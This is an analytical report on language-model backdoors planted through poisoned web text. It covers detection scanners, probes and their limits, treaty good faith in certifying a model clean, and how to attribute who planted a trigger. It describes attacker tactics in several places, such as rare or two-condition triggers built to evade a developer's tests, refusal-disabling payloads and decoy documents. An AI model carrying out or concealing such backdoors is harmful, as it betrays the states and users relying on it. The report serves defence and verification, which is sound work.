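Running more tests of the same kind does not help. The failure rate A measures is q × s, where q is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger and s is the attack success rate. If the trigger is a rare string, q is zero however many prompts A runs. A also cannot try every possible string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token sequences, and trying each one once at 1,000 tests a second would take about 4,000 years.

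*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the search somewhat easier. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and the paper notes that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact string.

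Triggers that occur in normal work are easier to find, provided the tester's environment resembles the target's. If C chose file paths containing the name of A's developer, the developer would probably set off the backdoor while using the agent on its own machines. If C chose the name of one of B's ministries, A would have no particular reason to test for it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a further precaution an attacker could take, which is to make the backdoor need two conditions at once, such as signs of an American codebase and a company name that would not come up in the developer's tests.

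Questioning a model also reveals little about subtler dispositions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model were rarely able to tell models with a hidden loyalty from ordinary ones.

### Recovering a trigger from the parameters

Someone who has the model's parameters can do more than question it. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues exploits the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. It works in four steps:

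1. It feeds the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue in 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its own poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the one it would otherwise give.
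4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had a backdoor with a fixed response, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It doesn't need the trigger or the payload in advance, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The detection rate for fixed-response backdoors ranged from 67% to 100% across model families.

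The 88% figure probably does not apply to C's backdoor. If it did, a clean result would cut the odds that the model has one by a factor of about eight. But the team tested models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and planted every backdoor through fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a large part of the data and share the chat format of the scanner's prompts. A few hundred poisoned web documents scattered through a pretraining corpus may not surface at all in 510 attempts.

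Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the limits of the company's scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor, including those that developers plant to identify their models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

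*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) applied a trigger-reconstruction scanner, also with 510 settings, to 18 models poisoned without an explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of clean models. However, fragments of the planted bias appeared in the text from all 18, so a person reading the output might have noticed something the score missed.

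The same paper reports that the scanner recovered nothing from two models whose backdoors worked every time. Those models had been trained to predict only the answers, so they had probably never learned to write the trigger. Pretraining teaches a model to predict all of the text, including the trigger, so C's poison would be easier to extract in that respect.

Triggers defined by meaning are a further problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, studied an easier task in which the inspector already knows the planted action and has to find only the meaning that triggers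 it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A would often be in a similar position, because it knows which behaviours it fears most even if it does not know the triggers. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to test what an inspector can do in this position. The inspector had the model's parameters but not the training data or a clean model for comparison. One group of backdoors switched off refusals, as B's trigger does. The inspector could check any candidate string by adding it to harmful requests and counting how often the model complied.

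Finding good candidates was much harder. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use the model's gradients to build a string token by token, but these produced ordinary jailbreaks and never recovered a planted trigger. They also tested a list of some 24,000 random tokens, on which they had put the real trigger, and ranked them by success rate. The real trigger stood out clearly wherever the backdoor worked well, which shows that A could recognise the trigger if it were among its candidates. For a trigger of one token, A could try the whole vocabulary, but for a longer string it would need another source of candidates, such as text leaked by the model or rare strings from the corpus.

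Some of the poisoned models in *ToxScreen* became easy to jailbreak in general, an indirect sign of tampering that an inspector might notice without finding the trigger. *ToxScreen* also reports that backdoors and ordinary jailbreaks work through different mechanisms inside the model, which would help B show that its string is more than a jailbreak. It concludes that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

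### Reading the model's hidden states

Other methods look at the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes detected with an AUROC above 99% when experimental sleeper agents were about to misbehave. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Some probes worked even though the researchers had trained them on general contrasts that contained no information about the trigger.

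A probe would help A more while the model is in use than before A signs a certificate. It can respond only when the trigger is in the input, and A does not have the trigger before certification. Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one request in a million contained the trigger and the probe wrongly flagged one normal request in a thousand, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

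*LLM Forensics* (2026) used a technique that breaks hidden states down into simpler features to separate prompts containing a trigger the researchers already knew from other prompts. The separation was almost perfect in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Switching off some of these features suppressed the planted behaviour, a harmless change of language. Once A had B's trigger, it could use such methods to study the backdoor and perhaps disable it, but A would not have found the backdoor with them before then.

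A could also try to remove any backdoor from a model without first finding one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a specialised form of adversarial training, applied to hidden states, that removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary safety training even though the trainers did not know the trigger. A would still not know whether the model had contained a backdoor.

### Whether a backdoor can be impossible to detect

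If some backdoors were undetectable in principle, A could argue that no effort would have been enough. The best-known argument that such backdoors are possible comes from Goldwasser and colleagues (2022). *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows how a malicious trainer can add a digital signature check to any model, so that only the holder of a secret key can produce inputs that trigger the backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the model cannot detect the change.

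Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain simple learning methods, a backdoor can escape detection even by someone who has the complete model and all its training data. In their proof, the trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm draws. The researchers think these results decisively undermine existing ways of holding outside trainers to account.

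In both constructions, the person who plants the backdoor controls the model, its training or at least the random numbers. C controls none of these, because it only publishes text. The proofs therefore apply to a developer that plants a backdoor in its own model or to an insider with access to the training code, but they do not show that C could plant an undetectable backdoor.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses this difference in a proof. To work as intended, a backdoor must respond to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, so the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If ordinary training can learn that rule from a certain number of labelled examples, an inspector with the same number of examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule too hard for the inspector to learn would therefore be too hard for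 the model, and the attack would fail.

He tested this on four models of 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which lists were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the poisoned data, the backdoored models sorted new lists correctly 86% to 94% of the time. A second set of models, trained as inspectors on the same number of labelled lists, was correct 85% to 93% of the time. The hard rule used a secret weight for every position, as some encryption schemes do. Under it, both the backdoored models and the inspectors stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

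The proof helps A only if the inspector already has a representative set of triggers and non-triggers. Kaneko says that the parameters alone do not supply them, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. In another test he generated examples with an existing trigger-search method, which was given the planted response but not the trigger. The method worked well when the backdoor required up to eight separate strings to appear together, and mostly failed when it required ten.

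The proof also doesn't cover poison that an attacker has optimised against the secret, as Bouaziz's team did. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy in this way. So as far as anyone has shown, an outsider's backdoor is discoverable in principle, but A may still have had no practical way to find it.

### What A and B could each find

A has the corpus, the training code and the parameters. B may have the parameters, but a state that fears theft is more likely to let B only send queries. The table shows what published results suggest each could find without a tip-off.

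| Planted behaviour | A, with corpus and parameters | B, with parameters | B, with queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, fixed response | A scanner finds most cases planted by fine-tuning; nobody has shown this for web poison | The same | Almost nothing |
| Rare string that switches off refusals | Can check any candidate string, but has no dependable way to get candidates; rare strings in the corpus are one source | Can check candidates, but must do without the corpus | Ordinary jailbreaks, which B may mistake for a backdoor |
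| Everyday trigger, such as a name or file path | Likely to find it if the trigger occurs in A's own work | Likely to find it if the trigger occurs in B's own work | Likely to find it if the trigger occurs in B's own work |
| Trigger defined by meaning | No dependable method | No dependable method | Chance finds |
| Bias without a trigger | Measurable with direct questions | Measurable with direct questions | Measurable with direct questions |

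Giving B the model's parameters would close much of the gap between the two states, because most of the new methods need the parameters and few need the corpus. A's one large advantage is that it holds the corpus, so it has a chance to stop poison before training. A can also look for the source afterwards if it has kept records of what it trained on. But Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing, behavioural tests and parameter inspection seriously underdeveloped, so even full access would not give B much certainty.

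B's main advantage is that it uses the model in its own ministries, on its own files and in its own language, and C may have chosen a trigger that occurs only there. B would then be more likely than A to discover the poisoning, and A's failure to find it would be weak evidence that A had searched carelessly.

It is also hard for B to judge A's effort from queries alone, because B cannot tell whether A ran a scanner, how strict A's filters were, or whether A ignored a warning. If a rare string triggers a fixed response, scanning for it now takes so few resources that a developer who has skipped the scan since early 2026 would struggle to defend the omission. But B may have found a rare string that switches off refusals, and if the poison was in the pretraining data, no published method would have given A a good chance of finding that trigger.

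A can ask B how it learned of the trigger. If B could only query the model, it could hardly have found a long random string by testing. Either the trigger came up in ordinary use, or B searched for a jailbreak and found one unrelated to poisoning, or someone told B about it. Until B explains this, A has reason to doubt that anyone planted the trigger.

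## What a state can certify in good faith

A had no reliable way to find C's trigger when it signed its certificate, so it did not lie. But it told B something as fact that it could not know. Whether a state may do that depends on what good faith requires.

### Good faith in treaty law

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for agreements between states. Article 26 obliges the parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 31 obliges them to interpret it in good faith, following the ordinary meaning of its words (Trans-Lex's online copy, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, 1969). The convention does not define good faith. The United States never ratified the convention, but Salmon (2011), in *1969 Vienna Convention*, a chapter of an Oxford legal commentary, concludes that the rule in Article 26 is customary law, which also binds states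 that have not joined the convention.

On a narrow reading, good faith forbids only deceit and sabotage. The drafting history gives this some support. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the draft for the UN's International Law Commission, proposed an extra sentence forbidding acts "calculated" to frustrate a treaty's objects. The commission left it out because it thought good faith already implied the duty. If "calculated" means "intended", A committed no such act. But in legal English the word can also mean "likely", which would help A less.

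A broader reading of good faith requires a party to act reasonably as well as honestly. Salmon quotes a 1997 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, on a treaty about dams on the Danube. The court held that good faith obliged Hungary and Slovakia to apply the treaty "in a reasonable way" that allowed its purpose to be realised. It also held that this purpose should prevail over the literal wording. If A and B made a treaty so that B could rely on A's models, a certificate issued without grounds would defeat the treaty's purpose, even if A believed the certificate was true.

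Good faith applies to A's certificate even if it doesn't rest on a treaty. In the early 1970s Australia sued France to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and other officials announced publicly that the 1974 series would be the last. The International Court of Justice (1974) held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to, even if no other state accepts the declaration or offers anything in return. Good faith makes the declaration binding, and other states may rely on it. The court concluded that Australia's claim no longer had an object because France had promised to stop.

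In that case, a French embassy had at first written that the coming tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", and Australia complained that France had made no firm commitment. The court relied on later statements without this qualification. It added that declarations limiting a state's own freedom of action should be interpreted narrowly. A state that relies on another's certificate therefore has reason to insist on precise wording.

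France made a promise about its own future conduct, which it controlled. The court did say that declarations about "factual situations" can create obligations, but it described an obligation to act consistently with the declaration. A can keep a promise to run a test, but acting consistently with a false statement about its model won't make the statement true. Neither judgment concerned an honest statement of fact that turned out to be wrong, so neither settles whether A needed grounds for its certificate.

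### The argument against certifying absence

The evidence on poisoning and detection suggests an argument that no state should sign the certificate that A signed:

1. To certify something in good faith, a state needs adequate grounds for believing it.
2. Outsiders can poison a model trained on web text so cheaply that its developer cannot assume nobody has done so.
3. No test now available gives adequate grounds for believing that a model has no planted behaviour.
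4. So no state can in good faith certify that a model trained on web text has no planted behaviour.

The conclusion follows only if "adequate" has the same meaning throughout. If a state sets a low standard for adequate grounds, its tests may meet that standard.

The obvious objection to requiring a state to have grounds for what it certifies is that good faith is about sincerity. Someone who sincerely believes a false statement on thin evidence is careless but not acting in bad faith. On this view, State A did nothing worse than trust its own tests.

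The ICJ's demand for reasonable conduct fits a certificate better than a test of sincerity alone, because a certificate is useful only if someone else relies on it. If sincerity were enough, A would do best not to test at all, since a scan that raised an alarm would stop it from signing, while a state that never scanned could sign with a clear conscience. B would then learn least from the certificates of states that had barely tested. B also cannot see into A's mind, so it can judge A's sincerity only by what A did. This is an argument about how to read the law, and a tribunal could decide otherwise.

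A more serious objection is that A could mean its certificate as a guarantee, accepting the consequences if someone finds a backdoor. An insurer similarly guarantees payment for a fire without having grounds to believe that the house will not burn. A could give such a guarantee in good faith with no evidence, provided it was willing and able to pay. But B would then learn nothing about the model from the certificate, and might use the model for work in which no payment could repair the damage. A would also have to make clear that it was offering a guarantee, because "the model has no hidden behaviours" is a description under the ordinary meaning that Article 31 requires. What A would owe if the description proved false is a question of state responsibility.

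**Whether A may assume that its corpus is clean.** No one has confirmed a case of one state planting a backdoor in another's model. It is also uncertain whether such a backdoor would survive post-training, which prevented poisoned web text from disabling refusals in the experiment closest to B's discovery. States sign many documents without ruling out every conceivable sabotage, so A might argue that it can ignore this kind until someone shows that it happens.

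A's certificate, however, covers every planted behaviour, not only the kind that B found. Gibberish backdoors and one that made an agent run an attacker's command survived clean post-training, so some behaviours can get through. The lack of confirmed cases proves little. The certificate also gives C more reason to corrupt the model, because the more B relies on A's word, the more secrets and systems B will entrust to the model. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that the risk is zero, but it does not show that poisoning is likely, and there is no published figure for how often it happens.

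**How good the grounds must be.** Grounds come in degrees, and a test that misses some backdoors can still be worth something. Suppose A starts with some estimate of the chance that its model contains a backdoor, then runs a scanner that detects a share d of backdoored models and raises no false alarms. If the scanner finds nothing, the odds of a backdoor (the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there is none) fall to

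odds after = odds before × (1 − d)

The table converts the odds back into probabilities. The 88% column uses the detection rate of Microsoft's scanner in tests on backdoors that produce a fixed response, all of them planted by fine-tuning.

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After a clean scan, if d = 88% | After a clean scan, if d = 50% | After a clean scan, if d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
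| 1% | 0.12% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

If A could show that it belonged in the top row, it might have adequate grounds for some purposes even without a scan. A remaining chance of one in a thousand may be acceptable for a model that translates tourist brochures, but it is far too high for one with access to military networks. A cannot show which row or column applies, however, because nobody knows how common poisoning is, and nobody has measured d for backdoors planted through web text. A may therefore have some evidence that the model is clean, but it cannot say how much.

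The argument therefore succeeds against an unqualified certificate of absence for a high-stakes model. It is weaker when the stakes are low, and it fails against a state that openly offers a guarantee instead of a description. It also applies only to models trained on text that outsiders could have influenced. Baker and colleagues mention reducing that influence by requiring public datasets to be so old that planting something in them beforehand would be impractically slow. A model trained this way would know less about recent events and would probably perform worse. The restriction would make poisoning harder for C but not impossible, because C may have started years ago.

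### Three ways to word the certificate

State A could certify a fact ("there is no poisoning"), a belief ("we know of no poisoning") or its own conduct ("we took these steps"). The table compares them.

| Certificate | False when | Dishonest when | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: "there is none" | The model contains a planted behaviour, whoever planted it | A knows of one, or knows that it cannot tell and hides this | A is confident or willing to take the blame, but B does not learn why |
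| Belief: "we know of none" | Someone whose knowledge counts as A's knows of one | The signatories know of one, or took care not to find out | A admits to knowing of none |
| Conduct: "we took these steps" | A skipped a step or misreported a result | A did so on purpose, or left out a test that raised an alarm | Which tests the model passed, and so which behaviours have become less likely |

If C planted the trigger, a certificate of fact was false from the day A signed it, although A was sincere. A certificate of belief would have been true, as would a certificate of conduct if A had done what it listed, and B's discovery would not change that. Either of these would protect A from an unfair accusation, but B would still have a dangerous model.

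If A's own government had ordered the backdoor, both the certificate of fact and the certificate of belief would be lies. A certificate of conduct could still be true, because A could run every agreed test and report the results accurately, knowing it had chosen a trigger that none of the tests would find. B should therefore not accept a certificate of conduct alone. If B also asks A to certify its belief, a guilty state has to lie, and a defector or a leaked document could expose the lie.

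If one of A's employees planted the backdoor, whether "we know of none" is true depends on who "we" includes. The officials who signed may be unaware of a backdoor that an engineer at the developer knows about. A useful certificate would name the bodies that A asked, such as the developer, its main contractors and the intelligence services. It would also need to cover warnings about possible backdoors, because a developer that ignored one might truthfully say it never knew of a backdoor.

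It is easier to investigate what people know than what a model contains. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and note that they have strong precedents. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They warn that a government could confine a violation to a small, well-vetted group, and that AI may reduce the number of people these projects need. Witnesses can reveal a backdoor that A or an employee planted, but not one that C planted, because nobody at the developer knows about it.

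When states certify plants for export, they already declare both what they did and what they believe. In the model certificate of the International Plant Protection Convention, officials of the exporting state declare that they have inspected or tested the consignment by official procedures and consider it free from the pests that the importing state has listed. They do not promise that it contains no pests at all. A could likewise declare that it ran a named scanner and a named set of tests, that it disclosed every alarm, and that it knows of no behaviour in the model that is on a list agreed with B. A's task would be harder, because plant inspectors know what the pests on their list look like.

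Agreeing on the steps in advance prevents A from choosing only easy tests. But if the two states publish the list, C can write documents that pass. Baker and colleagues discuss the same problem when a state wants to cheat an inspector, and suggest that the parties open some checks to public scrutiny and keep others confidential. That would also suit A and B, although A would need to know most of the steps because it has to carry them out.

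A could also make promises about its future conduct, such as to rerun the tests when better ones appear and to tell B of any alarm. Such a promise is closer to France's declaration than any statement about the model is. A public promise made with the intention of being bound would bind A without a treaty. If the promise were part of a treaty, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention would bar A from citing its own laws, such as those on state secrets, to justify breaking it.

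### What training records can prove

B can trust a certificate of conduct more if A keeps records that others can check. For training data, these records usually start with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same code under a modern function. Before training, A runs the corpus through the function and gives B the code, often called a fingerprint. A cannot later swap in a different corpus without B noticing, even though B has not seen the text.

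A can also prove that one document belongs to the corpus without showing the rest. A hashes each document separately, hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code remains, which it gives to B. With 155 million documents, this takes 28 rounds. To prove that a document is included, A shows B the document and the 28 neighbouring codes needed to repeat the pairing. The codes take up less than a kilobyte in total. B recomputes the final code and checks that it matches the one A gave.

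The fingerprint is of little use unless A also keeps the corpus, since nobody can reconstruct the text from the fingerprint. Storage is cheap. At four bytes per token, 260 billion tokens take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk, and 10 trillion tokens would take up about 40 terabytes.

Having the corpus does not prove that A trained the model on it. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check this. Developers save snapshots of a model during training. A verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring snapshots, repeats the training between them on the declared data, and checks that the result approximately matches the later snapshot. Results can differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because the chips introduce random variations. In some experiments, these variations were small compared with the traces that cheating left.

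Random checks catch large frauds much more reliably than small ones. If A divides the run into 10,000 segments and lies about 100 of them, repeating 300 randomly chosen segments will catch at least one false segment about 95% of the time. If A lies about only one segment, the chance is 3%. In a 260-billion-token run, each segment would contain 26 million tokens, enough to hold 250 poisoned documents of the length used in the gibberish experiment. Baker and colleagues regard verifying a rule on 90% of a leading model's training data as within reach of their methods, but they do not promise the same for a rule on all of it, and a backdoor needs far less than the remaining 10%.

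A cheating developer could also try to deceive the check, for example by joining segments from different training runs. Only the few joins would look wrong, so random sampling would probably miss them, and a low-compute test of every segment would work better. Other defences require the developer to start from verifiably random parameters and to use the data in a verifiably random order. The verifier can also test whether each snapshot has memorised the text it saw most recently. The random order would also stop an insider from saving poison for the last stretch of training. But random ordering does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data along the way, so the later stages would be harder to check.

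Repeating parts of the training requires a computing centre that both states trust, because A must bring its data and parameters there. Scher and Thiergart call such a centre "a tall order". Alternatively, A's chips could sign a certificate listing the code and data that produced a model. A limited version of this already exists, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. They point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module made by Intel in 2020, although it had a high security certification.

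Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they would show only that A used the data it declared. Baker and colleagues distinguish between a false declaration and one that is honest but breaks the rules, such as an accurate list of training data that includes forbidden biological sequences. If A's records include C's documents, they fall into the second category, but A does not know that they break the rules.

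The records protect A against one suspicion. B could claim that A wrote the poisoned documents after the discovery and inserted them into its stored corpus to blame C. A fingerprint of the corpus taken before training lets A prove that the documents were already there. The fingerprint does not show who wrote them.

### Testing the data and the model

To go beyond proving which data A used, B would have to test the data itself. Baker and colleagues list several ways of doing so, and they consider malicious data that creates backdoors one of the reasons for trying. They do not think that such tests could complete any part of verification on their own. All of the tests have trouble with documents like C's:

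- Inspectors can compare the frequency of words or tokens with what they would expect from ordinary text. C's few documents would be too small a share of the corpus to move the averages.
- A can show where its documents came from, for instance by giving their position in a large public dataset. C's documents would pass, because they really did come from the public web. Baker and colleagues themselves note that the sources may be compromised.
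- Inspectors can measure how well an existing model predicts the text. Random gibberish would stand out, but fluent prose that states a false rule about a trigger would not.
- A capable model can read the documents and flag suspicious ones. This would work best when the inspectors know what they are looking for.

Rechecking a model's training is easier than certifying that the model has no backdoor, because the verifier works with known inputs. As Baker and colleagues explain, the verifier only has to make sure that hidden code does not distort the results on those inputs. It does not have to find a backdoor that would respond to some other input, whereas a certificate of absence covers every input that anyone might type.

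Scher and Thiergart looked at testing the model instead of the data. They wrote that a useful test of another country's model requires that the parties know they are testing the right model, that neither steals the other's secrets, and that the test measures what matters. The first two requirements are engineering problems. State A could run the model in a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both states have approved, and the states could check that the parameters match those in use. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, though they doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

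They were less hopeful that the tests measure what matters. They wrote that the science of evaluation was young, and that verifying many important properties of AI systems might "remain elusive" even after engineers had solved the other problems. Detection methods have improved since, but a hidden trigger is still an extreme example of the difficulty.

A certificate can also draw on tests developed after A signed it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could securely save the material from a training run and analyse it again when methods improve. They propose this mainly to deter cheats, who could be caught by tests not yet invented. It would deter C less, because a later discovery of the backdoor might not identify C as its source. But if A had kept its corpus and parameters, a better scanner could reveal the backdoor before anyone used it. If A had promised to report new findings,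 it would then have to tell B, even though this would show that its original tests had missed the backdoor.

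## How to establish who planted a backdoor

B has found a trigger, and A blames C for it. But A's government or developer may have planted the backdoor deliberately, or an insider may have planted it without A's knowledge. The model's response to the trigger could also be an accident of training.

These explanations can overlap, since one of A's engineers may also work for C's intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny, because they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. If a chief executive plants a behaviour for personal gain, A's government is a victim too, although B may not believe it. Identifying the executive as the culprit would not settle whether the law treats the act as A's own.

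Banerjee and Aarne also warn that poisoned training data leave no obvious fingerprints in the finished model. B therefore has to rely mostly on evidence from outside the model.

### Poisoned documents in A's corpus

If A searches its stored data for the trigger and finds poisoned documents in the pretraining corpus, that fits its account. Poisoned examples in the post-training data would suggest someone with access to that data, since most of it comes from private sources. Banerjee and Aarne describe one exception. Some developers train their models on users' ratings, so an outsider could coax a model into bad answers and then rate them highly. In principle, C could include a trigger in those conversations.

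The wording of the training documents can help rule out an accident. If several hundred unrelated pages all pair the same rare string with an assistant that stops refusing requests, someone almost certainly wrote them to plant the backdoor. If the string appears only in a few discarded log files, the model may just be reacting erratically to text it has rarely seen.

If the search finds nothing, C could still be responsible. In the *Winter Soldier* experiments, researchers planted a secret response with text that contained neither the trigger nor the response. Banerjee and Aarne also cite work on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from examples that need not contain either. Another possibility is that A deleted the documents, but then its stored corpus would no longer match a fingerprint taken before training.

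Finding poisoned documents does not prove that they caused the backdoor, because A could have planted it in post-training and put the documents in the corpus as a decoy. B could test this if A had saved a snapshot of the model at the end of pretraining. The snapshot would not yet have learned to refuse requests, so B would first train it to refuse, using examples B had written, and then try the trigger. If the trigger switched the refusals off, the backdoor must have come from pretraining. If it did not, A's post-training would look more suspicious, though B's refusal training might have erased a backdoor that survived A's post-training. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and A would have to allow B's experts to train a copy of its model.

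### Who controlled the pages, and when the text appeared

An insider who can edit the pretraining corpus can add documents with false web addresses. B can check for this if an archive outside A's control holds the same text at the same address. The most useful such archive is Common Crawl, which is free and goes back to 2008 (Baack 2024, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*). An archived copy from before A's training began would show that the text was already public, so A did not write it after B complained. A page that first went online after A finished collecting its data cannot have caused the backdoor.

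A page's absence from the archive is much weaker evidence, because A's own crawler may have visited pages that Common Crawl never did. Baack quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who calls the archive "very, very small" compared with the whole web.

Records of who controlled a page are most useful when the attacker had to own it, for example by buying an expired domain, though the buyer may have used a false name. When an attacker posts comments on other people's pages, as in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the owners of the pages are innocent. They might have logged the IP address behind each comment, but B would need their help, perhaps years later, and the address might lead only to a rented server.

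### Whether other models show the same behaviour

If C's documents were on the public web, other developers may have collected them too. B could therefore try the trigger on models from other companies.

Researchers have already traced one accidental quirk to a probable source in training data. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) investigates "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that had appeared in published research. According to the AI Incident Database, the term reportedly began when a scan of scientific texts from the 1950s merged unrelated words, and a mistake in translating from Farsi to English later reinforced it. Witzenberger told Freethink (*AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*) that models older than OpenAI's GPT-3 did not produce the phrase, which gave the team a rough date for its arrival. The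 team concluded that it had probably entered GPT-3 through Common Crawl. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it.

No published work appears to use such a comparison to establish who planted a backdoor, so what follows is an inference from that case. If A or an insider planted the backdoor in A's post-training, models that other companies built independently should not respond to the trigger. If the documents were on the web, some of those models might respond to it. If a rare string switched off refusals in two companies' models and similar strings did nothing, that would be strong evidence that the backdoor came from data both companies had used.

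However, the two models must be independent. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a practice called distillation. The smaller model can then inherit the larger one's behaviour without seeing the same web pages, so B would have to check where each model's training data came from.

If the other models do not respond to the trigger, the result is harder to interpret, because their filters may have removed the documents or their post-training may have erased the backdoor. Nobody knows how likely documents on the web are to plant the backdoor in any one model. If the chance were 20%, five unrelated models would all be clean about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). If it were 50%, all five would be clean only 3% of the time.

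B should also keep the trigger secret until it has run these tests. After publication, articles about the trigger would enter new corpora, and later models might respond to it for that reason alone. Models released before the discovery do not have this problem. A's earlier models could also show roughly when the behaviour first appeared, and B could compare that date with the dates in the archive.

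### Who benefits from the payload, and who has used it

Almost any suspect could have a use for a model that drops its refusals, so B's discovery barely narrows the list. A payload that sends files to a particular server would be more informative, because someone had to set up the server. A trigger containing the name of one of B's ministries would suggest that the attacker was interested in B, but that could be true of both A and C.

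Motive is also easy to fake. States that sabotage others want to avoid blame, so C has good reason to choose a payload that seems to serve another state, D, and to rent servers in D. C could write the documents in D's language, and their style would prove little, since a commercial language model can write fluently in almost any style. A clue that C could easily have planted should count for little against D. Evidence C expected to stay hidden is stronger, such as an intercepted message or a payment to whoever ran the accounts.

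The use of the trigger may reveal more about who planted the backdoor than the payload does. If the trigger is a long random string, anyone who entered it into the model before B discovered the backdoor almost certainly knew what it did. If B runs the model on its own computers, it can search its logs for the string and find out which account entered it or who supplied the file that contained it. If A runs the model as an online service, A holds the logs, and B would have to trust that A had not altered them.

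### When A's evidence is A's own work

A state that wants a backdoor in its own model could also publish the poisoned documents itself, wait for its crawler to collect them, and pretend to discover them if anyone finds the trigger. The documents would be in the corpus, the archive would hold early copies, and other companies' models might show the same behaviour. All this evidence would be genuine, and it would be the same if C had published the documents.

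Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only A or C could have planted the backdoor, and that B considers both equally likely. Inspectors then find matching poisoned documents in A's corpus. The new odds are

odds of C against A = 1 × P(documents found, if C did it) / P(documents found, if A did it)

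Suppose, for illustration, that A and C are equally likely to be responsible before inspectors search the corpus. If C were responsible, inspectors would find documents 90% of the time and miss them the other 10% because C had disguised them. If A were responsible, it might normally use its own post-training data and leave nothing in the corpus, so assume that documents would turn up in only 5% of such cases. Finding documents would then make the odds 0.90 / 0.05, or 18 to 1, that C did it, which raises the probability from 50% to 95%.

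But the 5% assumes that a guilty A seldom prepares an excuse. The table shows what happens if A does so more often.

| Chance of finding the documents if A did it | Odds of C against A | Probability that C did it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 20% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 90% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the discovery gives B no evidence about who planted the backdoor. Finding 500 documents instead of 250 would not help, because A could have written 500 as easily as C could. Including insiders and accidents would complicate the calculation, and an insider could also have published the documents.

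The more readily B accepts documents in the corpus as proof of innocence, the more A is tempted to plant them. If B always accepted them, a guilty state would always make sure that some were there. They would be easy to publish and would not even have to be capable of causing the backdoor.

Several things limit the trick. If B holds a fingerprint of the corpus, A has to prepare the trick before training, when it doesn't yet know whether anyone will find the trigger. A's agents have to publish the text, which creates witnesses. The text might also poison models that A's own ministries use, so B could ask whether A kept it out of the models it reserves for itself. If A filtered it out only there, A probably knew about it. B could look for the same pattern in C's models, but a careful state would accept some poison in its own models to avoid giving itself away.

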